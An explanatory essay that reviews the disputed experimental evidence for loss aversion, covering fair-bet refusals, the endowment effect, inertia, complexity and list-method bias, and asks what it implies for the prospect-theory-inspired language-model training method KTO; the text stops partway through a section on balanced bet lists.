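# The contested evidence for loss aversion and what it means for AI training methods inspired by it

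## What is loss aversion, and how did it enter AI training?

Loss aversion is the claim that people give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. It is part of prospect theory, the account of risky choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and extended in 1992. Economists have used it to explain share prices, working hours and voting, among other things. Since 2024, AI researchers have used it too, citing prospect theory to justify a family of methods for training language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) on human feedback. The leading method is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). Psychologists and economists disagree about how strong loss aversion is, when it appears and how to measure it.

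Suppose a coin toss wins you 100 dollars on heads and loses you 100 dollars on tails. The bet's expected value, the average of its outcomes weighted by their chances, is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0, so a person who cared only about the average would be indifferent between tossing and walking away. Many people walk away. Prospect theory accounts for this by supposing that people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point, the level that separates gains from losses, rather than by their total wealth. It also supposes that they count a loss λ (lambda) times as heavily as an equal gain, where λ is called the loss-aversion coefficient. At λ = 1, gains and losses weigh the same. If λ is 2.25 and value is otherwise proportional to money, losing 100 dollars weighs as much as winning 225, so the prize for heads must exceed 225 dollars before the bet becomes acceptable. Some people have a λ below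 1 and give gains more weight than losses, which Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) call loss tolerance in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*.

In the coin toss, the reference point is the money the person already has. This is a common choice for gambles, but Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023) point out in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* that the theory does not specify the reference point. For example, an employee who expected a bonus of 500 dollars and receives 300 may feel a gain of 300 or a loss of 200.

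### The value function of 1992

The figure of 2.25 has a specific source. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated it from the choices of 25 graduate students, together with a curve that turns each outcome into felt value. For an outcome of x dollars, counted from the reference point, their value function is

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

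with a median α of 0.88 and a median λ of 2.25. (They allowed gains and losses to have different exponents, but the two medians came out equal.)

The formula combines three ideas. The first is the reference point, x = 0, which decides which line of the formula applies. The second is diminishing sensitivity, which α controls. Each further dollar matters less the farther one already is from the reference point. With an exponent of 0.88, the first 100 dollars of gain add about 58 units of value, while the step from 1,000 to 1,100 dollars adds about 38. Diminishing sensitivity also applies to losses, where it makes people more willing to gamble because a second loss hurts less than the first. The third idea is loss aversion, which only λ expresses. Winning 100 dollars adds about 58 units of value, while losing 100 dollars subtracts about 129.

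Prospect theory also includes probability weighting, the tendency to treat rare, extreme outcomes as more likely than they are and likely outcomes as less likely.

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) uses a gamble with an 80 percent chance of winning 100 dollars and a 20 percent chance of losing 100. Its expected value is 60 dollars, but most people would give it up for far less. Without probability weighting, and with λ set to 1 so that only diminishing sensitivity remains, the 1992 function puts the acceptable price at about 56 dollars. Restoring λ to 2.25 lowers the price to about 30 dollars, so loss aversion accounts for most of the discount in this gamble.

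Loss aversion can't explain why someone turns down a gamble in which every outcome is a gain, because the loss-aversion parameter λ never enters the calculation. This is why Brown and colleagues insist that only gambles mixing gains with losses can reveal it. Yet *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the training method, illustrates loss aversion with a person who might accept a sure 60 dollars to avoid a gamble that has an expected value of 80 dollars and no losing outcome. Unless that person already treats the sure 60 dollars as the reference point, the reluctance comes from diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting.

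The fitted curve is also only a summary of the students' behavior. When asked what prize would make up for an even chance of losing 100 dollars, they gave a median answer of 202 dollars. The formula with its median parameters gives about 251 dollars, because the curve flattens as amounts grow and a prize must therefore be more than 2.25 times the loss to feel 2.25 times as large.

### Two definitions that can disagree

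Studies define λ in different ways. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*, reported that "there is no agreed-on definition of loss aversion" and listed earlier estimates of the coefficient ranging from 1.43 to 4.8. The differing definitions are part of why these estimates are hard to compare. Two of the definitions matter most for the evidence.

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 definition requires that a loss of x outweigh a gain of x at every size, that is, −v(−x) > v(x) for all x > 0, where v is the subjective value of a gain or loss. The definition is simple to test because, under the 1979 version of prospect theory, a person who is loss averse in this sense will refuse every even-chance bet to win or lose the same amount, whether 3 dollars or 3,000.

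Köbberling and Wakker (2005), in *An Index of Loss Aversion*, define loss aversion as a kink in the value curve at the reference point. The curve is steeper just below that point than just above it, and λ is the ratio of the first slope to the second. They wanted an index that would separate loss aversion from probability weighting and from the ordinary curvature of value.

When gains and losses share the same exponent, as in the 1992 medians, both definitions give the same answer. When the exponents differ, the definitions can disagree. For example, a person with a λ of 2 might have an exponent of 0.9 for gains and 0.8 for losses. This person's value curve has a kink at zero, where it is far steeper just below than just above. But the curve flattens faster for losses, and once the stakes pass 1,024 dollars, a gain outweighs an equal loss. The person is therefore loss averse at the reference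 point but not for stakes of every size. Brown and colleagues also note that with unequal exponents, λ depends on the unit of money. If λ is the ratio between losing one unit and winning one, the same person has a λ of 2 in dollars and about 3.2 in cents.

Probability weighting can also make the definitions conflict. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon describe someone who is indifferent to an even-chance bet with equal stakes, which looks like the absence of loss aversion even though the person's value function can still have a kink. Suppose this person gives a half chance of winning a weight of 0.5 and a half chance of losing a weight of only 0.4, with value otherwise proportional to money. Indifference then requires each dollar lost to count for 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 dollars gained.

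Bleichrodt and L'Haridon conclude that the kink is the better definition, and their argument is sound within the 1992 theory. But measuring a kink takes a long chain of hypothetical choices, which they concede is more complex than offering people a bet, and the slope at a single point is little help in predicting how anyone will treat a large loss. The popular idea that losses hurt more than gains please is closer to the 1979 definition. A study can therefore count against loss aversion under one definition but not the other.

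### How feedback trains a language model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. A model trained only to predict text from the internet will continue a prompt but may not answer it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to write about executive orders, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, replied in two sentences.

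Part of that further training uses feedback. People, or models standing in for them, judge answers, and the training makes highly rated answers more probable and poorly rated ones less probable. Lambert describes the standard procedure in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect judgments about which answers people prefer and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they have the language model write answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model toward higher scores.

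Pursuing the score alone can ruin other things, such as grammar. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage, the reference model, and penalize the model in training for drifting too far from it. (The reference model and the reference point of prospect theory are different things, despite the names.)

The link to prospect theory depends on the implied reward, which compares the two copies of the model. An answer's implied reward is the natural logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of one in a million and the trained model gives it two in a million, the ratio is 2 and the implied reward is about 0.69. If training halves the probability instead, the implied reward is about −0.69, and if the probability doesn't change, it is zero. This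 logarithm is called a reward because, when a model balances a reward against the penalty for drift as well as possible, the logarithm equals that reward, apart from a fixed scale and a shift that is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the dollars in Kahneman and Tversky's theory with the implied reward. This is a large change, because somebody wins or loses money in the coin toss, while the implied reward is calculated from two copies of a model and can change without anyone gaining or losing anything.

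Training minimizes a function that engineers usually call a "loss", but that is better called the training objective here. The paper *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced an objective (DPO) that does not need the separate reward model. DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and pushes the implied reward of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one. The objective depends only on the gap between these two rewards. Lambert notes that both answers often become less probable during training, the rejected one more so. He also reports that full reinforcement learning tends to beat DPO and its relatives by a small margin, but that developers of leading models still widely use the simpler methods because they are easy to run and because the choice of data often matters more than the choice of algorithm.

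KTO trains on single answers, each marked desirable or undesirable, rather than on pairs. Much real feedback comes in this form, such as a user's thumbs up or thumbs down. Ethayarajh's announcement of the method, *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, gives the example of a company whose customer conversations end either in a sale or in no sale. KTO compares an answer's implied reward with a baseline, which estimates how far the trained model has moved from the reference model on answers in general. Training pushes desirable answers above the baseline and undesirable ones below it, and the push weakens once an answer is far from the baseline in either direction. The baseline stands in for the reference point, and the weakening push stands in for diminishing sensitivity. Two weights replace λ, one for desirable examples and one for undesirable ones, and developers can set them as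 they like.

### What "inspired by prospect theory" can mean

Later papers also trace KTO to prospect theory. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, introduces it as an algorithm "inspired by prospect theory in behavioral economics". This could mean that the theory suggested KTO's design, that it explains why the design works, or that KTO maximizes what users value. Each claim needs different evidence, and the sections below test all three.

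Ethayarajh wrote that the team arrived at the method "by studying the work of economists Kahneman & Tversky", and there is little reason to doubt it. This account of the method's history would be true even if loss aversion did not exist, so it is not a reason to expect the method to perform well.

Using prospect theory to explain why a training method works is more ambitious, and it does not require that the theory played any part in the method's invention. Ethayarajh and colleagues define a class of training objectives, called human-aware losses (HALOs), that fit a template drawn from prospect theory, and they attribute part of the success of existing methods to membership in this class. DPO belongs to it, although its inventors derived DPO from a mathematical link between models and reward functions. Liu and colleagues extend the argument to clipping, which limits how strongly a single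 update can change the model. Engineers introduced clipping to keep training stable, but Liu and colleagues prove that it reproduces a special case of the way people distort probabilities. To explain why these methods work, researchers would have to go beyond proving a resemblance and show that the features shared with human psychology are the ones that improve the results, and that a simpler account, such as stability, does not explain the improvement equally well.

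The claim about users relies most heavily on the psychology. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that KTO "directly maximizes the utility of generations", where utility means value to a human as prospect theory describes it. They use the label "human-aware" by analogy with software designed around the limits of its hardware, and say they do not mean that a simple formula is fully aware of human behavior. Even so, for KTO to maximize what users value, the value function has to describe those users, it has to apply to text as well as money, and the implied reward has to track what users gain or lose from an answer. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume a version of the second condition, that people distort the probabilities of a model's outputs in the same way as the probabilities of monetary prizes.

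Popular explanations tend to treat these claims as one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) justifies KTO on the grounds that humans feel losses more strongly than gains, so a thumbs-down should change the model more than a thumbs-up. But the same passage gives both label weights a default of 1, which makes the two marks count equally.

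## What was the original evidence, and what else could explain it?

The classic evidence for loss aversion is that people refuse two kinds of offer. They turn down bets in which they could lose as much as they could win, and people who own a mug turn down prices that buyers are willing to pay for it. Critics accept that both refusals happen at least some of the time, but dispute that loss aversion explains them, because a person who gave gains and losses equal weight might have other reasons to refuse.

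### Refusing a fair bet

In their 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that most people find even-chance bets with equal stakes "distinctly unattractive". They cited earlier research in support, including a 1974 study by Galanter and Pliner and a 1979 study by Fishburn and Kochenberger. In *Acceptable losses*, Yechiam (2018) re-examined the early studies and concluded that proponents of loss aversion had read too much into them. People in those studies gave very large losses extra weight but often treated smaller losses much like gains. According to Yechiam, some of the studies found no loss aversion at all, although later writers presented them as if they had. These findings are a serious problem for the 1979 definition, which requires a loss to outweigh an equal gain at every size.

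Much of the 1979 paper's best-known evidence concerns parts of prospect theory other than loss aversion. In one problem, 80 percent of 95 participants preferred a sure gain of 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of gaining 4,000. When the same amounts became losses, 92 percent preferred the gamble. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2022), in *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses*, rightly distinguish this reversal, called the reflection effect, from loss aversion, because neither problem asks people to weigh a gain against a loss. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, makes the same point about a problem in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people would rather save 200 for certain than take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but most prefer the gamble when the sure option reads "400 people will die". Popular accounts often use this as an example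 of loss aversion, although the second version offers no gains.

The 1992 experiment behind the figure of 2.25 did set gains against losses, but on a small scale. Tversky and Kahneman recruited 12 men and 13 women from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions. Each received 25 dollars for taking part, so the losses in the bets were imaginary. Fifty-six of the bets had only gains or only losses, so the evidence for loss aversion comes from eight other questions.

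In four of them, the students named the prize that would make an even-chance bet acceptable. The median answers were 61 dollars against a loss of 25, 101 against 50, 202 against 100 and 280 against 150. The ratio of prize to loss fell from 2.44 to 1.87 as the amounts grew.

The remaining four questions are more revealing. In one, the students compared two even-chance bets. The first would lose them 20 dollars or win them 50, and the second would lose them 50 or win them an amount that varied. The two became equally attractive when the second prize reached 112 dollars, so the students wanted 62 dollars more in winnings to accept a loss 30 dollars larger. Tversky and Kahneman then raised the three fixed amounts by 70 dollars, which left no possible losses. The students now wanted only 29 dollars more in the good outcome to accept 30 dollars less in the bad one. A general dislike of uncertain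 outcomes should have affected both versions. In the second pair of questions, the ratio of the extra money wanted in the good outcome to the money given up in the bad one fell less, from 2.01 to 1.35.

This is good evidence that the possibility of a loss mattered to these 25 people, but much weaker evidence that λ is 2.25 for people in general. Tversky and Kahneman stressed the qualitative pattern and offered the fitted parameters as a "parsimonious description" of their data.

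Ordinary risk aversion could also explain why people refuse a fair bet. In expected-utility theory, the standard economic account of risky choice, people care about their total wealth, and each extra euro matters less the more they have. Lejarraga and Hertwig give an example in which utility is the square root of wealth. For someone with 1,000 euros, winning 100 adds 1.54 units of utility while losing 100 removes 1.62, a ratio of 1.05. For someone with 100 euros, the ratio is 2.4. Losses outweigh gains in both cases, even though the utility function has no reference point or kink.

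Risk aversion can explain why people refuse an exactly fair bet, but it does not easily explain why the students wanted about twice the stake. With the same square-root function, the person with 1,000 euros would take the bet once the prize reached about 105 euros. A person with that function would demand 202 euros against a possible loss of 100 only if their total wealth were about 112 euros.

### Keeping a mug

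The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more once one owns it. In the classic experiments, which Kahneman and colleagues published in 1990, some participants received a mug and others did not. Owners then stated the lowest price they would accept for the mug, and the others stated the highest price they would pay. Owners asked for more than the others offered.

Loss aversion gives a simple explanation, since the owner would lose a mug and the buyer would gain one. If losing a mug mattered twice as much as gaining it, and both sides counted money at face value, a person who would pay $3 for the mug would demand $6 to sell it.

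Collins describes several other possible causes of the gap, drawn from the work of the marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker. A buyer's budget limits what the buyer can offer, but not what a seller can ask. Sellers may also be thinking about the market price while buyers think about how much they want a mug. And people may have only a vague idea of what a mug is worth to them. Someone who values it at between 3 and 6 dollars could sensibly refuse to pay more than 3 or to accept less than 6, without giving losses extra weight.

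The argument also risks being circular, because researchers have cited the endowment effect as evidence for loss aversion and then used loss aversion to explain the endowment effect. Collins finds this criticism fair but not very damaging, because the case for loss aversion rarely depends on the endowment effect alone.

Gal's own doubts began with a version of the mug experiment that Gal ran in 2003 as a graduate student at Stanford, according to Social Science Space's *Case Re-opened*. Gal found the usual gap, but the participants didn't seem to care much about the mugs, whether they owned one or not. Gal began to wonder whether they were simply disinclined to do anything.

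### Could it be inertia?

Gal and Rucker (2017) developed this suspicion into a general critique in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, which the *Journal of Consumer Psychology* published with replies in 2018. They start from a flaw in both classic designs, which is that the choice that looks loss averse also leaves things as they are. An owner who refuses to sell keeps the mug, and a person who refuses a bet keeps their money. If people need a reason to act and have no clear preference between the options, they will often stay put, regardless of how they weigh losses.

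Gal first looked for inertia where nobody had anything to lose. Participants imagined owning a quarter minted in one city and being offered a quarter minted in another in exchange. They tended to keep the one they had. Gal and Rucker later found the same with imaginary 20-dollar bills. These experiments show that inertia exists, but it may be very weak. Gal also cited research by others in which people swapped identical goods when they got a nickel for doing so. Collins points out that a nickel might have less effect on a choice between a mug and a chocolate bar, because people can't compare those as precisely as two coins.

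Gal and Rucker then removed the option of doing nothing. They asked some participants what they would pay to fix a phone and others what they would pay to get a repaired one. They also compared how willing people were to drive to fetch a notebook they had left behind with how willing they were to drive to get a new one. Both versions required action, and participants mostly saw one as avoiding a loss and the other as making a gain, but their answers hardly differed. This is weak evidence because nobody owned the phone or the notebook and nobody had to pay or drive. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, also objected that the scenarios were highly artificial.

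A more convincing experiment used real objects, a pen and a chocolate bar. In the usual version, participants received one and were then offered the other in exchange. They tended to keep what they had, which is the standard endowment effect. In the second version, participants again started with one object but had to actively choose whether to keep or swap it. Collins reports that roughly the same proportion then chose the pen whether they had started with the pen or the chocolate.

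Loss aversion should favor the object in hand in both versions, because a participant who swaps gives something up either way, whereas inertia should favor it only in the first. The result therefore supports inertia. A defender of loss aversion could reply that the forced choice changed the reference point, so participants no longer thought of the object as theirs. That may be true, but the defender would need to specify in advance which questions move the reference point. Otherwise the same reply could explain almost any failure to find loss aversion.

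Gal and Rucker apply the same argument to bets. When people must choose between zero dollars for certain and an even chance of winning or losing 10 dollars, and neither option is the default, they show little sign of loss aversion. Gal also reports a study in which more than 80 percent of participants said they would keep a stock that was as likely to rise as to fall. If the possible rise and fall are about equal, the stock is a fair bet that the owner has already accepted. A loss-averse owner should want to sell it, so keeping it fits a preference for doing nothing better than it fits loss aversion.

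Simonson and Kivetz agree that loss aversion is less universal than commonly believed, but still think it occurs on average. They put most weight on people's refusal of very favorable bets. Many people turn down an even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100, although the bet is worth 50 dollars on average. This is a strong objection because if a nickel is enough to overcome inertia when people swap identical goods, inertia alone seems unlikely to make them turn down a bet worth 50 dollars, though uncertainty about the bet's value might add to the inertia. The 1992 comparisons between two bets are also hard to explain with Gal and Rucker's account. The students couldn't decline both bets, yet they still wanted about two dollars of extra winnings for each dollar of extra loss.

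Higgins and Liberman (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion: Paying Attention to Reference Points*, agree with the critics of loss aversion but defend the idea of a reference point. They suggest that people are more sensitive to changes near a reference point, in either direction. For example, just catching a train feels better than catching it with time to spare, and just missing it feels worse than missing it by a long way. Neither reaction requires losses to weigh more than gains.

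Higgins and Liberman also argue that people may use several reference points at once, and that the status quo need not feel neutral. Someone focused on getting ahead may see standing still as failure and might work harder to improve on the status quo than to return to it after a setback, the opposite of what loss aversion would suggest. If they are right, reference points could matter even if people weighed losses and gains equally (λ = 1). That would leave some psychological support for KTO's baseline but none for giving undesirable answers a heavier weight.

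Gal and Rucker's original article asked why social scientists continue to believe in loss aversion despite the contrary evidence. They titled their rejoinder *Loss Aversion, Intellectual Inertia, and a Call for a More Contrarian Science*. The remaining disagreement is partly about what a general tendency would mean. Gal and Rucker hold that losses outweigh gains in some contexts and not in others, with no overall tendency either way. Collins notes that counting the published studies on each side can't settle this, because the count depends on which situations researchers chose to study.

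### When loss aversion disappears

Some of the relevant conditions were already known. In 2013, Eyal Ert and Ido Erev published six experiments that varied features such as the stakes and which option preserved the status quo, as Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021) describes. Losses outweighed gains in some settings but not others. According to Collins, loss aversion tended to appear when the safe option was the status quo, when the stakes or the nominal amounts were large, and when other bets on the list made a bet look bad by contrast. It also appeared in long experiments that gave no feedback and made the average payoff hard to calculate. Loss aversion disappeared when Ert and Erev removed these features.

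In the same year, Yechiam and Guy Hochman reviewed studies of even-chance bets with equal stakes. Lejarraga and Hertwig report that only four of the 24 studies found loss-averse choices. The review found no evidence of loss aversion in tasks where people chose repeatedly and learned the odds from the results. Where experimenters described the odds and payoffs in full, loss aversion appeared mainly at higher stakes. We can infer little about the average size of the effect from a count like this, since a small study can easily miss a modest effect. But finding loss aversion mainly at higher stakes is a problem for prospect theory, in which λ applies to small bets as well as large ones.

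### Paying attention to losses

People put more effort into evaluating possible losses than possible gains, even when their choices show no loss aversion. Lejarraga and Hertwig call this the attention–aversion gap. Losses can also cause more physiological arousal and more activity in parts of the brain than gains do. Researchers have sometimes treated such responses as support for loss aversion, but a person can examine a bet's possible loss closely, feel nervous about it and still accept the bet.

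How bad a loss feels is also separate from how it affects a decision. Gal has written that people do not rate the pain of losing $10 as more intense than the pleasure of gaining $10, and in some studies of small sums the gain had the greater impact. Collins disagrees and thinks losses do tend to have more psychological impact, but stresses that this pain need not make people loss averse in their decisions. Prospect theory's λ describes choices, so neither attention nor reported feelings can establish its value.

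### Could it be a mistake?

A person may choose as if losses weigh more than gains without caring more about them. Oprea (2024) argues in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* that much of the behavior behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of working out what a bet is worth. To test this, Oprea asked people to value sets of 100 boxes containing sums of money. In the lottery version, a participant would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. In the version Oprea calls a mirror, the participant would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100. A mirror looks like a lottery but pays a fixed amount, so it has a correct price.

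Two of the tasks measured loss aversion. In one, 50 boxes each contained a loss of 10 dollars and the other 50 each contained a prize. Participants went down a list in which the prize rose in steps of 2 dollars, and on each row they chose between the boxes and zero dollars for certain. With a prize of 14 dollars, the mirror pays

$$\frac{50 \times 14 - 50 \times 10}{100} = 2$$

dollars for certain. A participant who chooses zero on that row gives up 2 dollars and avoids no risk at all.

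Oprea recruited 184 participants online for the main experiment. Their choices between lotteries and zero implied a λ of between 1.5 and nearly 2. Their apparent loss aversion was about 80 percent as strong with mirrors. Participants whose valuations of mirrors departed further from the correct price in the direction of prospect theory tended to depart further with lotteries too. The correlation was 0.62 across all the tasks, including those designed to measure probability weighting. Only 14 percent of participants showed the prospect-theory pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea found similar results in further samples, which brought the total to 673 people.

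Oprea concludes that patterns such as loss aversion are largely mistakes rather than expressions of what people want, and that economists should not build them into judgments about people's welfare. This would also undermine the claim that KTO maximizes value to users, because even a value function that matched people's choices perfectly might reproduce their errors.

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants made at least one error on comprehension questions about the instructions. Among the remaining quarter, the median participant valued mirrors close to their correct price and lotteries much as prospect theory predicts. Participants more likely to have understood the task also showed loss aversion more often with lotteries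 than with mirrors.

Uri Simonsohn gave further evidence of confusion on the blog Data Colada. About 21 percent of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 more highly than a 90 percent chance of the same prize, compared with about 3 percent in earlier experiments. Even among people who had made no errors on the comprehension questions, 12.4 percent gave incoherent answers.

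Careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. A 10 percent chance of 25 dollars is worth 2.50 dollars on average, which is near the bottom of the list of possible prices, so someone who picks a row at random will usually pick a higher price and seem to overweight the small chance. For a 90 percent chance, worth 22.50 dollars on average, the same person will usually pick a price that is too low. In the loss-aversion tasks, random answers would push the estimate of λ above 1 if the list extended further above the fair prize than below it. Data Colada argues that carelessness could also explain the correlation between answers about lotteries and answers about mirrors, since a participant who is careless with one set will probably be careless with the other.

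Oprea (2025) replies in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the result changes only if one both discards three quarters of the participants and switches from the mean to the median. Among participants who made no errors, the mean valuations of mirrors still showed loss aversion and the other prospect-theory patterns. About 75 percent of these participants' departures from the correct price went in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors remained similarly strong. Oprea adds that the questions were meant to teach the task. Participants had to keep trying until they answered correctly, and their error rate fell sharply as they went on.

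The critics have the better argument about the stronger claim. If most people who understand the task price mirrors correctly but still treat lotteries as prospect theory predicts, then complexity can't be the whole explanation. Simonsohn reports that most participants who made no errors did this. Oprea's reply shows that people's mistakes with mirrors tend to lean in a particular direction, but careless answers could produce much of that lean. In a separate reply to Data Colada, Oprea denies rejecting prospect theory, arguing that it has always been a description of behavior and that researchers have long been unsure exactly what it describes.

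Simpler experiments should help, because careless participants can't drift toward the middle of a long list of prices when they are choosing between just two options. Two such experiments have produced conflicting results. Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries. George Wu, one of the critics, found large differences between the two. Data Colada highlights results from Wu's experiment in which people were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones with lotteries but not with mirrors. Those results involve only gains, so they are evidence about probability weighting rather than loss aversion.

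## Does loss aversion depend on the stakes and on how it is measured?

In the 1992 version of prospect theory, λ is the same whether the amount at stake is 5 dollars or 5,000. Small bets are a good test of this idea because losing 5 dollars rarely has serious consequences, which leaves people few reasons other than loss aversion to refuse. Losing 5,000 dollars could leave someone unable to pay the rent, so even a person who gave gains and losses equal weight might refuse the bet.

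### Why small bets matter

In expected-utility theory, people avoid risk only because extra wealth is worth less to them the more they have. The economist Matthew Rabin argued that this can't explain why anyone refuses a small, favorable bet. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) considers a person who, at any level of wealth, refuses an even chance of losing 10 dollars or winning 11.

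For this person, the 11 dollars they could win are worth no more than the 10 dollars they could lose, so each of the 11 is worth at most 10/11 as much, on average, as each of the 10. If they became 11 dollars richer, they would refuse the bet again, so the next 11 dollars are worth at most 10/11 as much as the previous 11. This decline compounds. By the 220th extra dollar, a dollar is worth at most about 3/20 of what it was worth at the start, and by the 880th, at most about 1/2,000.

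Adding up these shrinking blocks of 11 dollars puts a ceiling on the value of any prize:

$$11 \times \left[\frac{10}{11} + \left(\frac{10}{11}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{10}{11}\right)^3 + \cdots\right] = 110$$

One unit is the average value of each of the last 10 dollars the person already has. Winning an unlimited fortune adds at most 110 units. The same steps applied to losses, where each further dollar lost is worth more, show that losing 100 dollars takes away at least 149 units. The person must therefore refuse an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning a billion.

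Rabin gets similar results without the strong assumption that the person refuses at every level of wealth. Someone might refuse to risk 100 dollars to win 105 only while their lifetime wealth is below 350,000 dollars. At 340,000 dollars, that person would still have to refuse an even chance of losing 4,000 or winning 635,670. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) proves the general result for any utility function that always rises with wealth, but never at an increasing rate.

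Rabin proposed loss aversion as the solution. Someone with a λ of 2.25 refuses to risk 10 dollars to win 11 at even odds but will risk 100 for a large enough prize. Refusing the small bet doesn't imply extreme caution about larger ones, because the reference point moves with the person's wealth and the extra weight on losses stays the same. Loss aversion can also explain why someone might refuse a single bet with even odds of losing 100 dollars or winning 200 but accept a hundred such bets together. The hundred bets gain 5,000 dollars on average and have only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money.

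This argument made loss aversion attractive to economists, but it depends on people refusing small, favorable bets. If they treat small gains and losses alike, their choices are consistent with expected-utility theory at that scale, and a constant λ above 1 makes the wrong prediction.

### How a list of bets can create loss aversion

Many estimates of λ come from the list method. The researcher fixes a gain, pairs it with a series of possible losses, and records which bets the person accepts. In one widely used list, each bet offers an even chance of winning $100 or losing $10, $25, $50 or $100. The researcher estimates λ by dividing the gain by the smallest loss the person refuses. Someone who will risk $25 but not $50 gets a λ of 100 / 50 = 2.

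| Losses the person refuses | λ recorded |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 100 | 1 |
| 50 and 100 | 2 |
| 25, 50 and 100 | 4 |
| 10, 25, 50 and 100 | 10 |

Suppose people answer by tossing a coin for each row. Researchers usually discard inconsistent answers, such as accepting a loss of 50 but refusing a loss of 25. The five consistent patterns in the table are then equally likely, and the average λ is

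$$\frac{0 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 10}{5} = 3.4$$

although nobody in the sample has given losses any extra weight. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, make this criticism but print an average of 3.47. They assign a λ of 1.33 to a person who refuses only the last bet, which would be correct if that bet had a loss of 75 dollars. With the listed loss of 100, the value is 1 and the average is 3.4.

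The bias arises because no loss on the list is larger than the gain. People who give gains more weight have almost no way to show it, but careless mistakes can easily produce a λ of 4 or 10. The order of the rows may add to the bias. Zeif and Yechiam suggest that when losses grow steadily down the page, some people treat the list as a multiple-choice exam and pick the bet with the smallest loss as the best answer. Lists that ask people to accept or reject a bet also make refusal the status quo, so the inertia that Gal and Rucker describe favors refusal.

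Measured loss aversion may even depend on the direction of the question. *Measurement-induced focusing and the magnitude of loss aversion* (Harinck, Van Beest and colleagues, 2012) reports three studies of coin-toss bets in which the measurement method changed the size of loss aversion by drawing attention to either the gains or the losses.

### Car buyers and millionaires

The largest defense of loss aversion at small stakes used lists of this kind. In *Moderating Loss Aversion*, Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020) studied 17,720 people, partly to answer the complaint that earlier research relied on students for whom 100 dollars is a lot of money. One sample was 360 German-speaking adults who had recently bought a family car, and the other four came from surveys of American households between 2010 and 2016.

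The car buyers considered coin tosses that would win them 6 euros or lose them between 2 and 7. Their average λ was 1.12 (95 percent confidence interval 1.07 to 1.17). This is above 1, but the same scoring rule would give an average of about 1.37 if every consistent pattern of answers were equally likely, so 1 is the wrong benchmark. About 48 percent of the car buyers were willing to risk 5 euros to win 6. These results are weak evidence that most people are loss averse over a few euros.

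The American surveys produced much higher values. The 2010 survey offered a gain of 20 dollars and the other three offered 100. The average λ was between 3.3 and 3.7, and the median was 2 in every survey. Random answers to the 100-dollar list would give almost the same figures, with a mean of 3.4 and a median of 2, so the average λ is a poor measure of how reluctant respondents were to take these bets. They were reluctant, though. Only about 4 percent accepted an even chance of winning or losing 100 dollars, and 25 percent were willing to risk 50 dollars to win 100, whereas random but consistent answers would have produced 20 and 40 percent.

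Even among the more than 3,000 respondents with a net worth above a million dollars, only 22 percent would risk 50 dollars to win 100. Losing 50 dollars makes no practical difference to a millionaire, so this is good evidence against the idea that people refuse such bets because of the effect on their total wealth. The result does not rule out inertia or the influence of the list.

Mrkva and colleagues also found that older people had a higher λ in all five samples, and the pattern held after adjustments for income, wealth and retirement. People with less education tended to have a higher λ in the American surveys, but this difference nearly vanished after many adjustments. Among the car buyers, those who knew more about a feature, such as fuel economy, were less loss averse for that feature but not for others.

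The last result is hard to attribute to intelligence or general carelessness, since the same person could be more loss averse about comfort than about fuel economy. Mrkva and colleagues think that people without settled preferences form them on the spot and tend to consider the possible loss first. However, the estimates for car features came from comparing hypothetical buying and selling prices, which could differ for several reasons besides loss aversion.

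### What happens when the list is balanced

Zeif and Yechiam first repeated the coin-toss list and the 100-dollar list with 400 people recruited online and got similar results. An even chance of winning or losing 6 dollars was accepted by 22.8 percent of participants, and the same bet for 100 dollars by 6.8 percent. Shuffling the rows of the coin-toss list lowered the average λ from 1.59 to 1.32, but shuffling made no clear difference to the 100-dollar list.

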